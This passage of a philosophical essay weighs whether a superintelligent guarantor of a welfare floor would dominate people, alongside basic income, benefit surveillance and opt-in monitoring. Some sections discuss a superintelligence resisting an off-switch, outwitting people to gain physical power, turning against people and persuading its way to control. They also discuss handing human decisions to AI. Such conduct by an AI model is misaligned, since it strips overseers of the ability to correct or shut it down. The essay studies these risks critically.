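Pettit says that a decision need not be arbitrary, and so need not dominate, if the people affected can "more or less effectively contest" it. A guarantor might therefore follow published rules and explain every intervention. The hermit could appeal before it moved him, but the captors could appeal only after the rescue, which would come too late if it waited for them. Courts could award compensation for false alarms, and a legislature could lower the floor or take away the power to override people's choices.

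These rules would prevent many abuses, but Sparrow would ask who could enforce a court's ruling against the guarantor. A human ruler needs soldiers, clerks and police officers, who sometimes refuse to obey, but a superintelligence that ran its own machines would need nobody's cooperation. If it followed court orders only because it was inclined to, people would still depend on that inclination.

For people to have real control over the guarantor, someone other than the guarantor would have to be able to switch it off. But anyone who can switch it off can also stop it from rescuing someone. If each government held a switch for its own territory, the floor would not protect people from their own government. Giving the switch to a worldwide majority would leave out any minority that most people wanted to keep down. Giving people more control over the guarantor therefore makes it less able to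 guarantee protection to those whom others are oppressing.

One way to reduce this conflict would be a switch that could only turn the guarantor off everywhere at once. A government that wanted to keep its prisoners hidden would then have to persuade the rest of the world to give up the floor too. The switch would give people a check on a guarantor that went badly wrong, though it would be much too drastic to correct a single mistake. Sparrow would doubt that any switch could work against a superintelligence that wanted to stay on.

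Goldstein and Salib would avoid the problem by adapting markets and democracy instead of creating radically new institutions to govern the far future. One of their arguments for democracy is that it corrects errors. Voters can see that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge without bloodshed, even if they don't know which policy would be best. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more when technology makes it easier for a bad policy or a long-lived dictator to last.

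Goldstein and Salib also respond to the fear that advanced AI could lock in one set of values for ever. The scenario they criticise requires a "dominant institution" with military and economic power that nobody can contest. They say no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights help prevent one. They don't discuss a guaranteed floor, but a guarantor that no captor or state could shut out would be close to the institution they hope to prevent.

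Their argument about markets suggests that a floor of resources might not need such a guarantor. The standard theorems of welfare economics imply that when markets have no failures, nobody can improve on the market outcome for one person without making someone else worse off. Governments can then choose the distribution they want through lump-sum transfers. Even a superintelligent planner could not improve on this in principle, though it might run the system more cheaply. Goldstein and Salib add that public policy cannot depend on having a "perfect AI overlord". But the theorems apply to people who trade freely, not to the captive, whose captors would take any transfer she received.

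Democratic error correction may also miss her. Voters notice a recession because they live through it, but they may not know how many people are locked in houses. Goldstein and Salib suggest that constitutions should prevent ordinary majorities from changing some rules about AI voters, as the US Bill of Rights does for certain freedoms. A society could entrench a welfare floor in the same way, and courts could then order a government to look for captives. But enforcement would still rely on human officials, who overlook things and sometimes ignore court orders.

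Goldstein and Salib also consider asking a superintelligence to do humanity's moral thinking, since it might do millions of years' worth of reflection in an hour. In the illiberal version, society has to obey its conclusions. In the liberal version, the AI can propose policies and defend them in public, but it has no special power to carry them out. Goldstein and Salib are unsure the liberal version would have much effect, because the AI might fail to convince people. With a welfare floor, the liberal version would let the AI inform people, who would decide whether anyone should use force. There is also a danger that a superintelligence would be so persuasive that it would hardly need any other power.

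### Whether a floor adds to the power of a superintelligence

Pettit's definition depends on what someone is able to do. A superintelligence might be able to find and free every captive on Earth whether or not anyone had asked it to. In that case, a welfare floor would only permit it to use an ability it already had, and people would have lost their freedom when they built it.

Sparrow could accept all of this, since he objects to building a superintelligence, not to any particular use of it. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids letting AIs take charge and is less bad than doing so. A liberal who is willing to build a superintelligence can't consistently reject the floor merely because the guarantor would be powerful, if the guarantor would be just as powerful without the floor.

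But a superintelligence might not start with all of this power. If people only let it answer questions from a data centre, it would have no sensors in anyone's kitchen and no machines that could overpower a kidnapper. To enforce a floor, they would have to give it both, close enough to every home for help to arrive in time. Sparrow replies that it could get these by outwitting people. He may be right, but handing them over would at least make that power easier to gain.

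Permission to intervene also affects how people respond. If an AI with no authority to enter homes broke into a house, the neighbours would know something had gone wrong and might be able to organise against it. If breaking into houses were part of its job, they would assume it was rescuing someone, so a guarantor that turned against people could do a lot of harm before anyone realised.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

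In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much a superintelligence should be allowed to do. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should "surrender some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Mills's sources described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

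Mills writes that Amodei and others think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases, preventing disasters or keeping people from harming themselves. This argument is close to the case for a guarantor, and keeping people from harming themselves can mean overriding their choices. Mills also quotes earlier remarks to the New York Times, from February 2026, in which Amodei said that people would want to leave "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, but that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in humans, perhaps on a basis derived from human values. Such an economy would need a separate floor,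 because a floor does not depend on earning rewards.

Executives at other companies objected to a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Elon Musk had recently repeated his view that under superintelligence humans would become "like pet Labradors", much as Minsky had predicted that humans would become pets.

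Amodei responded on the day the report appeared. In the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Amodei wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called handing over governance "a terrible idea", the phrase Altman had used earlier that month about a gradual handover. Amodei said he had mixed views on handing over tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software.

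Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its original report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that his post did not address his previous remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

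The remarks Mills quoted are compatible with the denial if "life-critical cases" means tasks such as driving and diagnosis. A guaranteed floor is harder to classify. A machine that checks pulses, calls ambulances, informs people or delivers food is performing a task, while one that overrides people's choices about their own lives is governing them. Shielding and removing fall in between. Police officers do both under laws that other people wrote, which makes the work look like a task. But a superintelligence that could overpower every police force, and that decided for itself when to do so, would be more like a government than a police officer.

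The writer Scott Alexander openly defends handing control to an AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as willing to let a godlike AI "arrange the world as you see fit" once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could be sure of that. She also objects that people would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided, and finds it hard to see what democracy would then mean. This second objection is about collective liberty, which people could lose even if nobody interfered with them individually. A guarantor that only enforced a welfare floor would take away much less of this liberty, provided people still decided where the floor was and what it measured.

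In a lecture at Harvard in October, OpenAI's Dean Ball described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people hold this view because they share "the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), the published version of the lecture, Ball says that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. People who believe that a superintelligence will take control whatever they do may not bother to limit what they let it do, which could help make their belief come true.

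### Private domination

Individuals can dominate people, as governments and machines can. Sparrow says that anyone who has lived under another person's whims will recognise what he means by domination, and mentions many women and employees in particular. The captive's captors dominate her as thoroughly as a superintelligence could, and they also interfere with her every day. A defender of the floor can therefore argue that a guarantor would reduce domination, because captors, violent husbands and cruel employers could no longer do what they liked to the people in their power.

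Sparrow's side can answer that the guarantor would be a stronger master over both the captor and the captive, and over everyone who had no master before, so it would not make these people anyone's equals. Someone with a private master can hope that the police, a neighbour or a relative might help, but if the guarantor turned against people, there would be nobody stronger to ask.

Counting the people who are dominated would favour Sparrow. Suppose 1 person in 100, or 80 million people, live under a private master, and a guarantor would free them all but dominate everyone. The number of dominated people would rise a hundredfold. But this count treats a woman whose captors decide when she may eat as no worse off than a hermit who might never notice the guarantor. Pettit's definition allows for degrees, since one party dominates another "to the extent that" it can interfere arbitrarily. A guarantor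 that could enter a house only to free a captive would dominate the hermit very little. A superintelligence that could do anything to anyone would dominate him more completely than the captors dominate her, although he would probably still prefer his situation to hers.

Most people in the captive's position would accept a powerful guarantor to get out of the house. The hermit has less to gain, unless he expects to become too old or ill to stop others from controlling him. Many employees could escape a cruel boss if they had enough money to quit, so for them the power to supply might be enough.

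## Giving everyone resources without watching them

Supporters of unconditional provision would have the guarantor give everyone the same resources, enough to live on, and never check how anyone was doing. This changes the promise from a minimum level of welfare to a minimum level of resources, and leaves the outcome to each person.

### An income, a stake or a share of the Solar System

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs made the best-known philosophical case for an unconditional income in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He argued that real freedom requires the means to do what one might want to do, as well as the absence of coercion. In his view, a just society protects everyone's rights, including their ownership of themselves, and then gives as much real freedom as possible to those who have least. He concluded that it should pay everyone the highest income it can sustain. It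 should pay in cash, because food or housing would suit some people's plans better than others', and it shouldn't require work, because that would favour people who like working.

Critics object that giving everyone an income would let idle people live off those who work. Rawls wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. Van Parijs replied that the income could come from things no living person had earned, such as natural resources, inheritances and good jobs. If a job pays more than it would take to attract another qualified worker, the holder collects a rent on a scarce asset, and a surfer who leaves the job to someone else gives up a share of that rent. If machines did nearly all the work, the critics' objection would be much weaker, because the surfer would hardly be living off anyone's labour.

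In *The Stakeholder Society* (1999), the Yale law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed giving young Americans a single payment of $80,000 each as they entered adult life, to spend on college, a business or anything else. A 2 per cent annual tax on wealth would pay for it at first, and recipients who could afford to would repay the stake with interest when they died. The plan was mostly unconditional, but people who had not finished high school would get only the interest on their stake.

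Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario also gives people a stake, but a far bigger one, a six-billionth of the Solar System each. Including the Sun, that share weighs about 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, roughly a third as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid. A footnote to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* considers the danger of humanity "cloning itself into abject poverty" three subjective seconds after superintelligence arrives. This could happen if minds could copy themselves at enormous speed and the Sysop redivided everything each time a new one appeared.

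His solution is to divide the matter once and require anyone who creates a new citizen to provide for it. He calls the required amount a Minimum Living Space. It might be enough computing power for the new mind to think at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe, or only until mining probes return from Alpha Centauri. If a person's share is S and the Minimum Living Space is m, the share can support at most S/m minds, however quickly its owner copies himself. If every new mind received an income instead, there would be no such limit, and people could raise money by copying themselves.

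But enforcing this rule would take the same access to private computers as preventing hell polises, so even a floor made entirely of property rights would need some monitoring.

### What it costs to check who qualifies

Most welfare states limit some of their help to people with low income or savings, so officials have to find out what claimants earn and own. Maréchal (2015), in *First They Came for the Poor*, describes how intrusive this has become in the United States. One young mother said her caseworker used her food stamp card to review her groceries item by item. Single mothers who can't or won't identify their children's father risk losing cash support. In 2011, a Californian family without an elderly member could qualify only if it owned no more than $2,000 in assets, not counting one car per licensed driver. Maréchal points out that tax rebates, which mostly go to richer people and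 total much more, require very little documentation.

Supporters of a basic income often call such conditions paternalistic as well as invasive. MacKay (2019), in *Basic Income, Cash Transfers, and Welfare State Paternalism*, thinks they use the charge of paternalism too often. On his definition, a government acts paternalistically towards someone only if it aims at that person's own good, acts without their consent, and is moved by (or expresses) a low opinion of their ability to run their own life. A rule against buying sugary drinks with food stamps might meet this definition, but a check on savings generally doesn't, because its purpose is to protect the budget. The charge of invasiveness therefore has to be justified separately, and three recent cases suggest that it can be.

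In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued parents who received a childcare benefit, mostly in the 2010s. The authority paid the benefit in advance and checked claims later. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a self-learning algorithm helped choose which claims to review, and a foreign nationality raised a parent's risk score. The count of victims was about 26,000 parents at first and later passed 40,000. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

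Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, failed because of a mistake in arithmetic. From 2015 to 2019 the government divided people's annual earnings, taken from tax records, by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings they had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no earnings for the other half. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she claimed benefits. The government demanded money back unless she could prove otherwise. It unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

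Britain has only just started using its new powers. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act became law on 2 December 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Banks and EMIs face detailed new information and account direct deduction obligations*. It lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) order banks to search accounts that receive any of three means-tested benefits, and other accounts held by the same person. DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) gives the example of a search for people who receive Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and have more than its £16,000 savings limit. The bank then sends DWP the holder's name, date of birth and account details, and explains how the account met the test. DWP may not ask about named people or individual transactions, and may not cut anyone's benefit on this information alone. DWP says overpayments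 cost £9.5 billion in 2024–25.

This is a little like the sealed device that reports only whether someone is below the floor, since the bank searches everything and passes on only the matches. The campaign group Big Brother Watch calls it mass "bank spying" in *What do the Government's bank spying powers mean for me?* (2025) and says more than 240,000 people signed its petition against it. The UK Government answers that officials won't have access to accounts or see where people spend their money. Both descriptions seem fair, because officials will see little about most claimants, but banks will have to search the accounts of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything.

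In *Benefits and banks*, an article for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, Sullivan expects the searches to flag landlords and other people who receive benefit payments on a claimant's behalf. DWP says it will destroy their records once it finds them irrelevant. Account holders won't always learn that a bank has flagged them. If DWP suspends a claimant's payments while it investigates, the claimant can't appeal against the suspension but can appeal against a later decision on whether she qualifies.

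DWP had issued its first notice and begun a trial with a small number of institutions by 2 November 2026, according to a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). It expects eventually to cover nearly everyone on the three benefits. A week later, a minister told UK Parliament that the trial was continuing and that the Act excludes the State Pension. The same day, Lynch (2026) reported in *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* that the chancellor, John Healey, had dropped a plan to let officials see the savings of people applying for Universal Credit. Jeffery (2026) attributes the plan to Healey's predecessor, Rachel Reeves, in *Labour still has an addiction to welfare spending*. The plan sounds very like the Act's measure, but it may have been a separate proposal for new applicants, because the minister gave no hint that the trial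 was ending.

An unconditional income would make all of these checks pointless. In *No More Benefit Cheats*, Duffy and Wolff (2022) argue that the idea of the "benefit cheat" adds to the burdens of poverty and that a reorganised welfare system should eradicate it. Nobody can cheat by lying about need if the payment doesn't depend on need. Claimants would also no longer have to prove their own failure, which Wolff thinks shames them.

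### Excluding the ineligible and finding the needy

The Dutch, Australian and British systems are all used to find people who are getting too much, whereas a guarantor would look for people who have too little. A false alarm in a fraud check may take away the money a family lives on, while a guarantor's false alarm may send someone an unwanted food parcel. These cases are therefore strong evidence against making help conditional, but weaker evidence against monitoring done only to offer help.

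But the two kinds of monitoring can use the same data. A bank that can list customers with less than £16 can just as easily list those with more than £16,000, so a government short of money could start using a system meant to find people in need to find people who are ineligible. Britain's law covers only accounts that already receive a benefit, so it can't be used to find people who have never applied. DWP says in *Background information and methodology note unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) that it measures the money people could get but don't, to help decide how to reduce that amount. But the searches described in its code of practice are for people who have too much in savings or have been abroad too long.

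Means tests also put off people who qualify. DWP estimated that in 2022–23 about 65 per cent of eligible households claimed Pension Credit, a means-tested top-up for poor pensioners. Nearly everyone entitled to the State Pension, which has no means test, receives it. If the 800,000 people below the floor in the earlier example claimed at the same rate as households eligible for Pension Credit, 280,000 would get nothing.

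About 97 per cent of eligible British families claimed Child Benefit until 2013, when the government began to tax it back from people with high incomes. Take-up then fell to around 90 per cent. Some of that fall was harmless, since many families who stopped claiming would have had to repay the whole amount. The gap in Pension Credit take-up also somewhat overstates the hardship, because some pensioners who don't claim are entitled to only a few pounds a week. Still, an automatic payment to everyone would reach many people who don't claim benefits that require a form.

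Unconditional provision would reach people below the welfare floor without anyone having to look for them, which for a liberal is the best argument for it. Whether it would bring them up to the floor depends on what they could do with the money.

### What people can do with the same money

Sen made the classic objection in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* Rawls had proposed judging people's shares by the primary goods they hold. Sen replied that a disabled person might hold the same goods as someone else and be able to do much less with them. He later listed other reasons why the same income leads to different lives, including climate, disease, local crime, what people in a community must own to appear in public without shame, and how a family divides its money.

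People differ in how much welfare they can get from the same payment, so equal payments that bring everyone up to a floor must be large enough for the person who needs the most. Suppose $20,000 a year is enough for most people, but 1 in 1,000 needs care that brings the total to $200,000. Paying all 8 billion people $200,000 would cost $1,600 trillion a year, about 13 times the IMF's figure for world output in 2026 at market prices. Paying the larger sum only to the 8 million people who need it would cost about $161 trillion in total, roughly a tenth as much, but would require finding out who they are.

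A society made rich by superintelligence might be able to afford to give everyone enough resources to reach the welfare floor, without monitoring anyone. But no amount would be enough for some people, because money can't cure a disease that nobody can treat.

Van Parijs recognized this problem and accepted some inequality. Before setting the universal income, he would compensate people with disabilities or few talents. This would continue until no one had a combination of abilities and resources that everyone, whatever they wanted from life, considered worse than some other person's. Even the leading case for an unconditional income therefore includes compensation that depends on each person's condition, and a society would need to know a good deal about its members to apply the test.

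Free services can reduce how much anybody has to know about people's lives. A hospital that treats whoever comes in learns about its patients' illnesses but doesn't have to monitor people at home. Patients choose to come forward, and only a doctor needs to hear the details. But this misses people who don't come in because they are unconscious, confused or locked in.

Several large experiments have measured what happens when people are given money. OpenResearch, a non-profit group that Altman helped to fund, ran one of the biggest in the United States. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate household incomes in Texas and Illinois, and randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. The others received $50 a month. In results from July 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to work than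 the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower.

In a companion paper, Sarah Miller and colleagues found that recipients felt less stressed and had more reliable access to food in the first year, but these gains had faded by the second. Recipients used more medical care, yet their physical health did not measurably improve, and the results were precise enough to rule out all but very small improvements.

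Trial results since then have been similarly mixed. In the American trial Baby's First Years, 1,000 low-income mothers received either $333 or $20 a month from around the time their child was born. In 2025 the researchers reported that four-year-olds in the two groups did about equally well on language, behaviour and the other main measures. In a German trial, also reported in 2025, 122 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years. They worked as many hours as the comparison group and were more satisfied with their lives.

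Cash had a far larger effect in rural Kenya. In an experiment across 653 villages, the charity GiveDirectly gave $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. Michael Walker and colleagues reported in 2025 that deaths before age one fell by 48 per cent. The benefit was greatest for families who received the money around the time of a birth and lived near a clinic with a doctor. Many more women gave birth in hospital, and women worked much less in the months before and after a birth. When the payments ended, death rates mostly returned to their old level.

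These results fit Sen's view quite well. Money saved lives where people were dying for lack of it and there was a doctor nearby. It did much less for the health of Americans, apparently because $1,000 a month couldn't solve most of their health problems. An income makes people richer, but how much it improves their welfare depends on what else they lack.

None of the trials tested a welfare floor. The payments were temporary and too small to replace a salary, and recipients could still fall back on whatever help they had before. The trials also measured averages, while a guarantee concerns the worst-off person. Suppose a payment rescued 1 recipient in every 1,000 from utter misery. OpenResearch's trial would on average have included one such person, too few for any statistical test to detect. So neither the weak average effects on health nor the good results from Germany show whether an income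 would work as a floor.

### The spender and the captive

Unconditional provision suits the contented hermit perfectly. His money arrives, and he can leave it in the bank.

The spender is harder to help, but the guarantor can limit his losses by paying him small amounts often. If he receives a stake of $80,000 at 21 and loses it at 22, he may have nothing for the rest of his life. Ackerman and Alstott knew that some people would waste their stakes, and thought a free society should let adults make that mistake. If he instead receives $20,000 a year in daily payments, he can lose only about $55 before the next one arrives. He could still borrow against future payments, so courts would have to refuse to enforce such loans. Neither measure requires monitoring how he lives. He would still go hungry if he lost each day's payment before buying food, and a guarantor that only provides means would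 have to accept this.

Small payments disadvantage people who would use a large sum well. In another Kenyan experiment with GiveDirectly, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared villages where each adult received about $500 at once with villages where adults received the same amount in instalments over two years. In 2023 they reported that the villages with single payments did better on most economic measures, including the number of new businesses. Paying everyone in instalments protects people who would spend a large sum too quickly, but it denies their neighbours this opportunity. A guarantor could let each person choose, but the people who need protection might then choose the single payment.

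The payments may even make things worse for the captive, because her captors would collect her money. If everyone on Earth receives $20,000 a year, each captive is worth that much a year to her captors. A guarantor could try to remove that incentive by releasing the money only to her in person and letting it build up until she came, but her captors might then bring her to the payment office once a month and stand beside her while she collected it. If she never came, her growing balance would be a sign that something was wrong, but the hermit's balance would grow too, and a guarantor that investigated such balances would be monitoring people's condition again.

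A payment reveals little about the person it is meant for. In 2010, Tokyo officials went to congratulate Sogen Kato, supposedly the city's oldest man at 111, and discovered that he had been dead for about 30 years. His family had been collecting pension money in his name.

### One payment for each person

Someone therefore has to check that each claimant is a real, living person who claims only once. If the payment is limited to residents, someone has to check residence too. These checks need much less information than a means test, but they can still go badly wrong.

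Britain's Child Benefit demonstrates this. A family can usually claim it whatever its income, although people with high incomes repay some or all of it. Entitlement normally ends after eight weeks abroad. In 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, compared its list of claimants with Home Office travel records and opened 23,794 enquiries. In a pilot the year before, 54 per cent of the matches it investigated involved ineligible claimants. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the figure for the full scheme was 38 per cent, so most of the people investigated were not confirmed as ineligible.

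Dunton (2026) explains in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* that HMRC had removed an early check against payroll records, which could have shown that a parent was still working in Britain. The National Audit Office reports in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* that the scheme saved £60 million and suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. The 8,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the 17,000 payments that HMRC had reinstated by January 2026. The missing check complicates the case for privacy, because HMRC would have made fewer mistakes if it had looked at more data.

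A worldwide income wouldn't depend on where people lived, so the guarantor could ignore travel, but it would still have to stop people from claiming twice. The most direct method is to compare every claimant's fingerprints or irises with everyone else's. Among 8 billion people there are about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs. If the scanner wrongly matched two different people only once in a trillion comparisons, it would produce 32 million false matches, each of which would wrongly flag someone as having already claimed. Keeping the number of false matches to 8,000 would require an error rate of no more than one in 4 quadrillion comparisons.

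Cryptography can limit what the guarantor learns from these checks. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described "personhood credentials", which would let people prove online that they are real people without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person only one credential, which the person can use with different services without leaving a trail that links their activity. A guarantor could pay anyone who held a valid credential and know nothing else about them. This would be much less intrusive than asking people what they earn or how they feel.

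But people without papers or readable fingerprints would be the most likely to miss out, and many of them are very poor. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a rule that made people confirm their identity by fingerprint to collect subsidised food. For households that had not already registered an identity number, the rule reduced the value of the food they received by about 10 per cent. A guarantor would have to find people like these, but only once each.

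Counting people also becomes difficult if minds can copy themselves. Two copies of the same upload might have equally good claims to be the person on the register, and a fingerprint wouldn't show which one is. Yudkowsky's rule requires whoever makes a copy to provide for it, so no one has to decide which one is the original.

### Paying for it without watching everyone earn

Paying 8 billion people $20,000 a year each would cost $160 trillion a year, more than the world's output in 2026. Even $1,000 each would take about 6 per cent of output. A generous unconditional floor therefore has to wait for much faster growth, and someone will still have to collect the revenue to pay for it.

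An income tax would bring back much of the monitoring that the payment was supposed to remove. If everyone receives b and pays a share t of their earnings y, each person ends up with:

b + (1 − t)y

With a universal payment of $20,000 and a tax rate of 40 per cent, a person who earns nothing keeps the full $20,000, and one who earns $50,000 pays it all back in tax. A means-tested benefit that shrank by 40 cents for each dollar earned would leave both with the same amounts. Under either scheme, an official needs to know a person's income. With the universal payment, the tax office would need this information for everybody, including the rich, who under most welfare systems never have to report their income to a benefits office.

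There is still good reason to prefer the tax, because under a means test a person who can't document her income may get nothing. With an unconditional payment, she gets the money first and any dispute about tax comes later. If people hide earnings, the guarantor loses revenue, but no one falls below the floor unless a great many do it. The tax office can therefore tolerate mistakes and delays that would be unacceptable in a system that decides who gets money for food. An annual income total also reveals much less than a list of groceries.

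Taxing a few things that are hard to hide would avoid most of the remaining intrusion (though not Nozick's objection to redistribution). Nobody can hide land or move it abroad. To tax it, a government needs a map and an estimate of each plot's value, and if the tax goes unpaid it can take the plot without investigating the owner's life. Large data centres are also hard to hide, since each can use as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. If superintelligent machines did most of the world's work, much of the world's income would presumably go to the owners of computing power, energy and land, so taxes on these might raise enough to pay for the floor. However, a tax on computing power would give people a reason to spread it across many small, hidden machines. To stop them, the guarantor would have to look inside private computers, as it must to enforce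 the Minimum Living Space.

Alaska has run a small version of this arrangement since 1982. It invests part of its oil revenue and pays a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, whatever their income. Applicants must show that they lived in the state for the previous calendar year and intend to stay. The dividend varies, largely because state politicians decide each year how much to pay out. It was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

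For Alaskans with other income, such changes are an annoyance. People who lived entirely on a guarantor's payments would depend on it for food, and it could ruin them without entering their homes. Anyone who values non-domination should worry about that even if the guarantor collected no information. Ackerman and Alstott's stake, or Yudkowsky's share of the Solar System, protects people better. A guarantor that turned against them would have to take what they already owned, whereas it could end an income by not paying. But an income is safer for a spender, who is likely to lose a stake anyway.

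## Guarantees that people choose to join

Cash leaves some people below the floor, and a guarantor could find them by asking people's permission to collect information about them. An opt-in guarantee covers only those who agree, and the guarantor doesn't monitor anyone else. If privacy is control over information, as Westin thought, people who join freely keep their privacy because they have decided what the guarantor may learn. Liberals already apply this reasoning to medicine, where a competent adult may refuse treatment that would save her life.

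The terms people agree to determine how much privacy an opt-in guarantee saves and whom it fails to protect. People could let the guarantor monitor them continuously, carry an alarm they set off themselves, or instruct the guarantor in advance to intervene even if they object at the time.

### Continuous monitoring by consent

Members who agree to continuous monitoring reveal as much to the guarantor as they would under a compulsory system, but other people keep their privacy. A larger share of alarms would probably be real, because people who expected trouble would be more likely to join. If members were ten times as likely as the general population to be below the floor, about half of the illustrative test's alarms would be real, compared with 9 per cent when it checks everyone.

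A small version of this already exists. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name someone for the company to alert if the user seems at risk of self-harm. If automated monitoring finds a serious concern in a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. The contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up but includes none of the conversation, which is a simple form of structured transparency.

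However, people opt in only to the alert, not to the monitoring. ChatGPT also responds to signs of risk in conversations with people who haven't named anyone to be alerted, for example by directing them to a helpline. A guarantor could similarly analyse everyone's data but call itself voluntary because it acted only on members' data. An opt-in guarantee protects privacy only if people can refuse the monitoring as well as the help.

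ChatGPT's crisis feature does nothing for people who never set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. When a producer asked the chatbot about the feature, it first suggested she was thinking of another app. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman said people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts might be more reluctant to sign up. Users can remove their contact at any time, even during a crisis.

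### Alarms that people set off themselves

An alarm reveals nothing until its owner presses it, so it protects privacy better than continuous monitoring. But the owner has to be able and willing to press it. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008) describes a study that followed 110 people over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year. Sixty-six fell at least once, and 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more. In 113 of 141 falls in which people were alone and couldn't get up, they did not use the alarm they had. People with severe cognitive impairment were especially likely to lie on the floor for a long time.

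Some participants thought alarms were irrelevant to them or worried about losing their independence. *The Personal Emergency Response System as a Technology Innovation*, a review of research on these alarms, adds that people forget to wear them, can't press the button, or can't let helpers in. Younger people would probably have fewer of these problems, but anyone may be confused or unconscious when they most need help.

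A reversed alarm, which goes off unless its owner presses a button every day, would alert others if the owner collapsed and would otherwise reveal very little about them. But a person who forgot one day in 200 would cause nearly two false alarms a year, and captors could press the button. A watch that detects falls doesn't rely on the wearer's memory, but it has to monitor their movements all the time.

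### Ulysses contracts

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens' song, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Psychiatrists call a similar arrangement a "Ulysses contract", or self-binding directive. As *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains, patients consent in advance to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis, and cannot revoke that consent during the crisis. A member of the treatment team also signs the directive.

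The contract's advantage is that it lets others intervene even when the person refuses help. But a relative, a doctor or a guarantor has to notice the warning signs it describes, which requires some monitoring. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands, including seven patients who had such contracts. Many of them valued early treatment, before a patient became dangerous enough for compulsory care under the ordinary rules.

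Patients who answer surveys tend to favour self-binding directives. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey sent to 20,134 people on a British charity's mailing list. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 77 per cent were in favour. Among those who explained their answers, 89 per cent of supporters said that illness distorted their thinking, while 40 per cent of opponents said that their thinking when unwell was valid. Only about 6 per cent of those contacted responded, so these figures may overstate support.

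Dutch law has provided for these contracts since 2008, but van Melle and colleagues report that very few people have completed one and that doctors rarely use them to provide compulsory care. They attribute this partly to slow legal procedures and to patients and professionals not knowing about the contracts. A superintelligence could handle the paperwork, but people might still approve of a welfare guarantee and never get round to joining.

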